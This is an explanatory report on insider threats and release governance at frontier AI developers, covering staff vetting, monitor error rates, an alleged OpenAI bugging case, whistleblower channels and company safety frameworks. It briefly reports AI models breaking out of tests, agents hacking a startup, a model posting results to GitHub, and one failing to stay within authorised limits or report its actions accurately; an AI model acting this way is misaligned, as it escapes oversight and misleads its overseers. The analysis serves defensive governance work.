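Checks designed for AI companies are still at an early stage. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, lists vetting for access to sensitive AI capabilities among the tasks on which companies and governments should work together. The experts didn't rate this vetting among their ten most important priorities. Government help could still matter, because a company can look up a criminal record but can't see what an intelligence agency knows about the people who contact its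 staff.

### During the job

People who handle American nuclear weapons go through repeated checks under the Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program. Before someone starts, an official reviews their personnel and medical records and interviews them. After that, the person and their supervisors, medical staff and colleagues must report changes that might affect the person's reliability. A commander can suspend someone from weapons duties for a few days, for example while they take medicine that makes them drowsy, and then let them return. The rules treat such a suspension as a safety measure, not a punishment.

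An AI developer could adopt that last feature without the medical files. An engineer at the example laboratory who was grieving, or who had begun to doubt that the model should be confined, could ask to come off the list of people who can copy the weights. The engineer would have little reason to hide the problem if pay and prospects stayed the same, but would be very unlikely to ask if doing so ended careers.

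Colleagues often notice warning signs but don't report them, or report them to someone who does nothing. Bunn and Sagan discuss Nidal Hasan, the US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. People around him had noticed increasingly extreme statements, yet his official evaluations stayed favourable. Supervisors may not want to accuse someone unfairly or lose a specialist who is hard to replace, and AI companies employ many such specialists.

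ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (2026) lists what CISA expects of a good insider threat programme. The organisation should know which assets matter most, assess the risk that individual insiders pose, and track access closely enough to limit both accidental and deliberate harm. It should also work directly with people who may be moving towards harmful behaviour, and step in before an incident.

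Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* (2026) explains that CISA published guidance in January on teams that combine several kinds of expertise. At an AI developer, the team would need a researcher who understands the work. If someone opened 300 internal test transcripts in a night, a security officer might be alarmed, but a researcher might recognise that the person was working to an ordinary deadline.

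Software can watch continuously for unusual activity. In FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access in the age of AI*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio argues that a valid login doesn't make the activity that follows safe. He advises organisations to learn how each account is normally used and investigate departures from that pattern. His company sells security products, but the advice suits insiders, whose logins are always valid. He also cites a US government bulletin reporting that 44% of the organisations surveyed had little or no view of what their AI agents were doing. A developer that can't separate an agent's actions from those of the employee who started it may suspect the wrong one.

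A company should vet staff again when they change roles. An engineer who moves from building the chat website to managing weight storage becomes a much more attractive target, and the check at hiring may have been light. The company should also cancel whatever access the old job required.

### Twenty-two flags, two insiders

Monitors make mistakes, and those mistakes matter more because real insiders are rare. Suppose two of a company's 1,000 staff are planning to take a model. The company's monitor catches 90% of real insiders and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. These rates are invented, and probably generous to the monitor.

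| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real insiders | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Everyone else | 20 | 978 | 998 |
| Total | about 22 | about 978 | 1,000 |

Only about 8% of the roughly 22 people flagged are real insiders (1.8 divided by 21.8), but a manager who hears that the monitor is "90% accurate" may assume that a flagged employee is 90% likely to be guilty.

The flag is still useful, because it raises the chance that a given person is an insider from one in 500 to about one in 12. That is far too high to ignore if the person can copy the weights. The company can pause that one permission for a couple of days, on full pay, while someone looks for an ordinary explanation. This would briefly inconvenience about 11 honest people for each insider stopped, which seems fair. Sacking all 12 would be unjust, and would give 11 honest people with inside knowledge a reason to hate the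 company.

A second check helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first's. If it also had the same error rates, about two people would fail both checks, and each would be about 80% likely to be an insider. But nearly a fifth of real insiders would pass at least one check and be missed. The errors may also not be independent. If the monitor flagged someone for working at night and the investigator also finds night work suspicious, the company has counted the same fact twice.

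Repeated monitoring would flag more honest staff. If the monitor ran once a month and its errors were independent each time, it would flag about 215 of the 998 honest staff at least once in a year. Nearly everyone would soon know a colleague who had been wrongly suspected.

Watching fewer people reduces the problem. If the example laboratory monitored only the forty who can copy the weights, it could expect about one flag a year, with an 18% chance that the flag was real. Close monitoring is also easier to justify for those forty than for an office manager who never touches the model, because the forty have accepted an unusual responsibility.

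### The recorder behind the television

The fullest public account of an AI developer investigating one of its own employees concerns a case still before the courts. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and permanent US resident, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of secretly recording meetings there. He has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has heard the evidence.

According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco around 30 September 2026. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier. Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that a team that searches for surveillance equipment found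 it during a sweep. The recorder's contents were encrypted, and OpenAI used its own AI models to help investigators analyse copies of the data.

The room had no camera at the time. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports the complaint's allegation that cameras elsewhere had filmed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he was not authorised to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which the FBI says filmed him entering and checking behind the television. He also allegedly left a bag in another room, and staff who opened it found his wallet, identification and a similar recorder.

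Little of the earlier behaviour would have looked suspicious by itself. The complaint says that Alfozan repeatedly used a workplace tool to ask about buildings, meeting rooms and calendars, but new employees do that too, and many people walk past a conference room. Flagging all of them would produce far more than 22 names. The pattern became informative once staff could connect it to a device, which they found by searching the room without suspecting anyone.

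OpenAI gradually limited Alfozan's access to its systems and offices, then suspended it, put him on leave and took back his equipment. It dismissed him on 9 October, the day of his arrest, and said it had timed this with the FBI to protect the investigation. Withdrawing access gradually is less likely to alert a suspect, but it lets the suspect keep some access for longer. If the suspect can copy model weights, the company should remove that ability first, perhaps as part of a routine change that affects several people.

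OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Nobody has reported that any model was released in the case.

The only charge is intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. In a court filing quoted in The Standard's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, prosecutors suggest he might have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They also allege that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI project.

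On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that the judge was troubled by the Saudi consulate's offer to pay the whole bond, because Alfozan might then lose nothing by fleeing. The family had held one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. Alfozan's lawyers said his wife had to leave under immigration rules, and that electronic devices found in his home monitored heating, water use and the cat's litter box.

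By late November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), these included dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September, many of them about possible trade secrets. If so, the recording had gone on for weeks before the sweep. Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to its government.

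Yet only days earlier, prosecutors had said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On 24 November, Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew, and said there was "no spy story" before the court for now. The next day prosecutors asked to have him returned to custody, and arguments on that request are scheduled for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, although the defence plans to ask for a delay.

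### Foreign staff

Cases like this strengthen calls to keep foreign employees away from the most capable models. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites a report that US officials had floated the idea before Alfozan's arrest, and that industry objections kept it out of an executive order in June. The export order that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that month also applied to its own foreign employees. Until the government lifted the order on 30 June, some of them couldn't use models their company had built.

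A week before that order, a presidential memorandum took the opposite approach. It told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their models, including by helping to vet staff. The *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* article favours this approach. It recommends that the government publish a framework for weighing the risk of giving a particular person sensitive access, so that companies know the rules before the next order.

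Supporters of a ban reasonably worry that a foreign government may have more influence over its own citizens, especially those with family at home whom it can threaten, and that an AI company may not be able to detect the pressure. But nationality is a very weak test for finding insiders. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 staff are foreign and, in the worst case for them, include both insiders. A ban would stop both, but it would also shut out 398 honest people. Each person it excluded would have a 0.5% chance of being an insider, compared with 8% for each person the monitor flagged.

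A ban could also miss the people it was meant to stop. US export rules generally don't count permanent residents as foreign persons, so the June order wouldn't have restricted someone with Alfozan's status. He also had a citizenship interview scheduled for November. Such a ban wouldn't have covered Snowden, who was an American citizen. Organisations can vet individuals, including citizens, for risks a ban doesn't address, such as an undisclosed job offer or a relative in danger.

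If a government can end a researcher's career by withdrawing approval, the researcher may hesitate to criticise the government or the company. The government should therefore give anyone it turns down its reasons, as far as secrecy allows, and a chance to appeal to someone who didn't make the decision.

### Leaving

A person who has just lost a job may have a grievance and may still be able to log in for a few hours. CISA's revised guide adds advice on what it calls adverse separations, and SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* describes a period of higher risk around forced or bitter departures.

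A developer can end a staff member's access to the weights just before telling them they are being dismissed, collect their equipment, and check what they copied in recent weeks. It should also stop any AI agents still running with their permissions. If the person held a share of a split key, the remaining holders need new shares and should destroy their old ones, so that the departing person's share no longer works with theirs.

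Most people who leave are no threat, and many will work for a competitor or an outside safety group, where they may be useful critics. A company should give people it dismisses the reason in writing, especially when the stated reason is security.

### Three dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on AI safety and on keeping models in line with human intentions. The company said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports. All three said the stated reasons were pretexts and that OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers.

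Balesni and Korbak had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and told him this only by phone or in person. Balesni wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing its intellectual property.

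Wang said the company dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She wrote that she had needed access to that inbox for earlier work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

OpenAI replied that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo it gave to journalists, the company wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." It also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter to its safety leaders, which urged it to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor models. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

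Nobody outside the company can tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish without exposing secrets or breaching someone's privacy, or the researchers may be right that ordinary contact with evaluators became a pretext for dismissing them. Either way, an employee who sees three safety researchers dismissed for reasons nobody will specify has grounds to avoid talking to METR. The three said their dismissals were already having this effect on former colleagues.

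Some of the damage was avoidable. If Wang's account is correct, a system that cancelled access when a task ended would have prevented both the temptation and the dispute. A leak monitor would also flag contact with an outside investigator, even when that contact is part of someone's job. A company could agree in writing beforehand what its technical contact may share, and log the exchanges. For dismissals like these, it could let an independent reviewer see the confidential evidence and confirm that the rule existed, that the employee broke it, and that others who broke it were treated the same way. The reviewer could publish the conclusion without revealing confidential details.

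### Somewhere to take a worry

Suppose an engineer at the example laboratory finds test results suggesting that the model is dangerous, and sees managers preparing to use it more widely anyway. The engineer can keep quiet, take the evidence to someone with the power to intervene, or act alone. A protected reporting channel makes taking the evidence to someone else safer and more likely to work. It can also help someone who is considering freeing the model out of concern for it, provided the people who run the channel take that concern seriously.

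California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company who can investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass reports to officers and directors at least every quarter.

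The retaliation rule covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Several of the forty people at the example laboratory could release the model but may only maintain storage machines, so the act might not protect them. A report that the model was suffering would not usually count as a warning of catastrophe either. A company can extend the same protection to all its staff and to moral concerns without waiting for the law to change.

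The company's monitoring also must not reveal who filed an anonymous report. An anonymous form is of little use if the employee fills it in on a work laptop that records every page they visit. The security team should have no access to the reporting channel's records, and a report should never by itself raise the reporter's risk score.

It's hard to know how many unilateral releases such a channel would prevent. Suppose that in the example laboratory, half of each person's 0.5% yearly chance of releasing the AI came from moral or public-interest motives, and that a good channel persuaded half of the people with those motives to report instead. Each person's yearly chance would fall to 0.375%, and the laboratory's yearly risk would fall from 18% to 14%. The channel wouldn't dissuade an engineer who wanted money, but it could bring in reports from colleagues who had noticed that engineer behaving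 oddly. It could also expose a dangerous deployment that no approval rule or egress limit would have stopped.

An employee will use the channel only if they expect someone to act on the report. Lemoine went public after feeling that his superiors hadn't taken him seriously. A useful reply gives the reasons for the decision, what would change it, and a next step if the employee still disagrees. When the complaint is about the chief executive, that step has to lead to someone the chief executive can't overrule or dismiss.

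## When leaders make the release decision

A reporting channel to someone the chief executive can't dismiss would be unusual at the example laboratory, where almost every other control is ultimately under the chief executive's authority. Approval rules, access lists and egress limits are meant to stop unauthorised releases, so they wouldn't stop one that the chief executive had authorised.

### Why controls on staff stop at the top

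A chief executive may be able to release a contained model without stealing it or breaking company procedure. Suppose the chief executive wants to sell access in October, although the safety tests will run until December. The chief executive can order the deployment, and if the rules require two signatures, two directors will probably sign. If the head of security refuses, the chief executive can appoint a new one, shorten the tests, or describe the launch as a small pilot that the testing rule doesn't cover.

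The laboratory's earlier figures left out the risk that its leaders officially release a model they should have kept contained. Suppose that risk is 2% a year (an invented figure). A shorter access list, an approval rule and monitoring for slow copying had brought the yearly risk from staff down to 0.3%, so the total is about 2.3%. Eliminating the staff risk would lower the total only to about 2%, while a board committee that stopped half of the leaders' mistakes would lower it to about 1.3%. The committee would need to hear about each release in time to stop it, and its members would need jobs that didn't depend on the chief executive.

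### The companies' frameworks

The leading developers have published rules for their own release decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and in August 2026 the company announced plans to revise it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.0 in September 2025.

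Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee who runs the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outside trustees who help choose the company's directors. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of staff, and the company's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the non-profit foundation that oversees it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
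|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | A risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis of a significantly more capable public model or a significantly riskier internal one | Any deployment, including some internal agents, that could plausibly reach a danger threshold not already dealt with | A model that reaches, or comes close to, a defined level of dangerous capability |
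| Who recommends | In-house experts, with comments from other staff | The Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety staff |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership | An internal governance body |
| Who can veto | The officer. The board and the Trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose | The Safety and Security Committee | The same internal body |
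| Who can grant an exception | No waiver procedure, but the board can change the policy | Leadership can relax safeguards if a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without them | No waiver procedure |
| What the company publishes | Risk reports, with a note of each redaction | Test results and the reasons for major deployments, sometimes redacted | Test results for major models |

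Anthropic's policy also requires outside review when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Trust can ask for a review at other times. The reviewers normally receive the report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it, and then have 30 days to comment. Their comments can embarrass the company over a bad decision but would usually come too late to prevent it. Anthropic is working towards having these reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

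### Whether the person who wants to ship can waive the rule

Anthropic's chief executive needs the Responsible Scaling Officer's agreement to approve a risk report. But the officer is a member of staff, and the policy doesn't prevent the chief executive from replacing them. The officer also makes the judgement calls about what the policy means, presumably including whether an argument about competitors plays a "major role" in a decision. That determines whether the board and the Trust get a vote.

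A company can also change a rule instead of waiving it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite removed that general commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, or if all its competitors with such models have strong protections that it hasn't yet matched. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing.

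Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops and the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. That is a serious reason, but the change still shows how little a voluntary commitment binds the people who can rewrite it. The board must approve changes to the policy after consultation with the Trust, and it approved five versions in less than five months. Some of the revisions strengthened outside oversight, including one in April that gave the Trust the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers.

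When Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from its security standard in May 2025, it argued that the few employees who might be able to steal a model didn't significantly affect the risk. It was thinking mainly of threats in which many people get unfiltered access to a model, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. The argument may be right about those threats, but it is much less reassuring if a thief publishes the weights, because everyone then has unfiltered access.

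At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend against a deployment, but the company's leaders make the final decision. They can also relax safeguards to respond to a competitor, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and its protections remain stronger than the competitor's. The last condition could still allow a large reduction in safeguards if the competitor had almost none.

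OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a real check on the company's leadership. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had formally requested two delays, that its requests for more information had caused others, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring into a more conventional company, reports this testimony and calls it encouraging. Under the agreements that allowed the restructuring, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, on matters of safety and security.

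The campaign also found weaknesses. Kolter was the only member of the foundation's board who didn't also sit on the company's board, although the agreements required a second such director by late October 2026. The committee's members were all part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that they had staff of their own for this work. (Altman used to sit on the committee himself. According to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI announced in September 2024 that he had left it.)

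A part-time committee depends on the company's staff to tell it what a model can do. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI soon had to apply the framework to its Astra model. At the framework's top danger level, Critical, a model needs extra safeguards even during development. OpenAI had not written down what those safeguards would be, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra because the model might have reached Critical in hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. The revised framework still wasn't out when the campaign published its report that month. OpenAI also unveiled GPT-6 Astra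 in September.

OpenAI took the danger seriously enough to stop work and add protections. But it was choosing the standard for a particular model while preparing to launch it, when it had the most to lose from a demanding one. A standard written a year earlier would have been less affected by that pressure.

None of the three frameworks physically prevents a chief executive from releasing a model. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, all companies in the industry have controls that would stop even their chief executives and most privileged engineers from misusing a model internally. It says it can't promise to meet its industry-wide recommendations alone. It does plan to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders. An alert about the chief executive would need to go to someone on the board, much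 as complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer already can.

A company could also give an outside trustee one share of the key that decrypts a retired model's weights. Then the chief executive couldn't publish that model without the trustee's help.

### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment usually has no launch date, press release or customers to complain if something goes wrong, and leaders may hold it to a lower standard than a public launch. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wants development to be safe whether a model stays internal or goes to users, "but when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar" (quoted in Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*).

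A lower standard makes sense if the model can harm only the people testing it, but the Hugging Face incident showed that others can sometimes be harmed too. Delaney and colleagues point out that an internal model may have access to training systems, safety tests and the company's code. They also expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because releasing them would help competitors. The most capable models could then remain internal for longer.

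The frameworks cover internal models unevenly. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Staff could therefore be using the model for weeks before anyone outside the company learns of the danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers agents deployed only internally if they substantially advance what AI can do. However, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets its legal obligations, applies to internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight.

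An internal deployment can also grow without anyone making a single large decision. A research team gets the model first, then the whole engineering department, and then agents running on it receive permission to change code. A company could guard against this by requiring a new review whenever the number of users doubles or the model gains a new kind of access.

Leaders can act cautiously even when no law requires it, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the internal model that had posted its test results on GitHub. One employee, quoted by Transformer, called it a good sign that the company had taken down "a well loved system" even though this slowed its own research.

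### Deadlines and warnings

A company can easily bypass a safety board that has no control over the model, as Microsoft did in late 2022. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint board to approve deployments of OpenAI's most capable models. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, using an early version of GPT-4, before the board approved it. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. Microsoft already had the model, so it could run it without the board's approval.

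The 2026 evidence concerns testing, not a launch. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the company's models broke out of their tests. They were worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the full account, carried by DT Next, executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

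The reporters saw the messages, so the account doesn't depend only on the employees' memories. But the two employees are anonymous, and outsiders can't tell what else the executives knew. The New York Times, which published the account in September, is suing OpenAI over copyright. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took safety concerns seriously, had slowed some development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

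If no rule required the monitoring that the employees wanted, the executives could decline to add it without waiving a rule. OpenAI later estimated that monitoring would have given early warning of the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests that the employees had identified a real gap.

Employees also told the reporters that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman wasn't closely involved. A check that applied only to the chief executive's decisions could have missed theirs. People well below the executives can also make decisions about testing. Not For Private Gain cites OpenAI's disclosure that its responders connected suspicious activity with the test on 27 June, but advised that stopping it "was not required".

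OpenAI's leaders didn't always put the schedule first. On 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference, the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October release. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised limits and accurately telling users what it had done, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

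Cancelling the release set OpenAI back at an awkward moment, so it is good evidence that safety staff can win an argument. But OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny by then, and having already launched three other GPT-6 models that month made it easier to do without a fourth. One of those three, GPT-6 Astra, had completed a simulated attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of test runs by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested it without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the figure doesn't show how often the released product would do this.

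In November, Axios reported that several employees of leading AI companies feared their executives would choose profit over safety when deciding whether to release new models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful*, the report drew on more than two dozen sources, and some of the employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Researchers were debating whether to release the newest models or keep them for internal use, and some wanted development to stop altogether.

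These fears show that not everyone close to the unreleased models trusts the process, and a company needs the people in that position to report problems. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers the month before probably weakened that trust. The fears don't prove that any executive has made such a choice, because the employees may underestimate how much their leaders worry or may not see the evidence that reassures those leaders.

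### What the law requires

Outside checks could bind leaders who can rewrite their own company's rules. So far, most of these checks require companies to describe their safety practices but let them decide how strict those practices are.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use of its models and protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. Leaders who dislike a rule in the framework can still replace it, provided that the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

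Large developers must also send reports on the risks of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of the bill would have made these reports public, but companies opposed that. According to Transformer, a single scientific adviser reviews the reports, and even the governor has no power under the act to make a company respond to a worrying one.

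The act requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, thought that even the Hugging Face incident seemed not to qualify. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same wording on internal use and takes effect in 2027, when a state regulator will be able to add detail. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require outside audits of whether companies follow their own plans, but it won't require auditors to assess the quality of those plans.

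The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with insiders most directly. Companies that sign it must protect against insider threats, which under the code include models that copy themselves out of the company's systems or carry out sabotage. They must also tell the EU's AI Office how they use a model, including any use to develop or oversee other models. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Delaney and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify whether it covers purely internal use.

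The main federal measure in the United States, a White House accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is also voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These could cover who may overrule a safety team, but a company that ignored a voluntary standard would mainly risk its reputation and the administration's goodwill.

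| Measure | Legal force | On internal deployment | On insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but one way to comply with a binding law | Tell the AI Office how the company uses its models | Protect against insider threats |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish an approach and send private risk reports | Describe how the company protects unreleased weights, and don't punish certain whistleblowers |
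| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in 2027 | Nearly the same as California | Describe how the company protects unreleased weights |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Depends on the standards due in January | Depends on the standards due in January |

Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which would take the final decision away from the company. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would be better placed than an outside regulator to notice a risky internal deployment. Most of the draft's measures would take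 18 months to start.

### Confidential reports about insiders

Publishing a detailed account of a company's defences against insiders would help a dishonest employee get past them, so companies have good reason to keep the details private. Regulators therefore can't judge those defences from public documents. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers describe them in a confidential annex to their reports on internal use.

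The annex would give the approximate number of employees and contractors at each level of access, with separate counts for those who can fine-tune a model, access its weights or use a version with fewer safety filters. It would also cover background checks, the number of people flagged as possible risks, security breaches, and tests in which experts pose as a malicious insider backed by a foreign intelligence service.

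A regulator that received such reports could ask why the example laboratory still let forty people copy the weights when a similar company allowed only ten. It could also see whether the laboratory's number rose before a major launch. The annex would be more useful if it also listed every time leaders overruled a safety recommendation, with their reasons. Executives would then know that someone outside the company would read those reasons within a few months.

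The regulator's copy would be worth stealing, so the regulator would need good security. It would also need staff who could tell whether a well-described defence was actually strong, which would be difficult for California's one adviser. Delaney and colleagues accept that reporting can't replace technical safeguards.

### The case against more vetoes

Every additional veto can stop a good release as well as a bad one. Suppose a board committee, an auditor and a regulator must all approve a model, and each independently blocks 10% of good releases by mistake. Together they would block 27% of good releases. A blocked model might have helped doctors, or helped programmers fix security flaws before criminals found them.

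Slower releases also cost money. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said that staff whose training runs didn't meet the new requirements had to wait for "as long as it takes". Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones, so strict rules may leave fewer competitors.

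But the three approvers would also stop most bad releases. If each of them independently missed 30%, fewer than 3% would get past all three. That justifies a long delay before a company publishes a model's weights, though one independent approval and close monitoring may be enough for a hosted model.

Vetoes may also concentrate power. The US order of June 2026, for example, led Anthropic to cut off two models for every customer. A government that can block any model can favour companies it likes, or demand something in return for its approval. A veto is narrower than the power to release, since its holder can't deploy anything. The law can limit it further by requiring written reasons, a deadline and a right of appeal to a court. Leaving the decision to the company also concentrates power, in a few executives whom the public can't vote out.

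The concern is strongest when the veto covers only public releases. A company whose release was vetoed could still use the model itself, giving its executives abilities that nobody outside could match or examine. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky private uses of advanced models. A regulator that judged a model too dangerous to release would then also have to decide which of the company's staff could keep using it, and for what.
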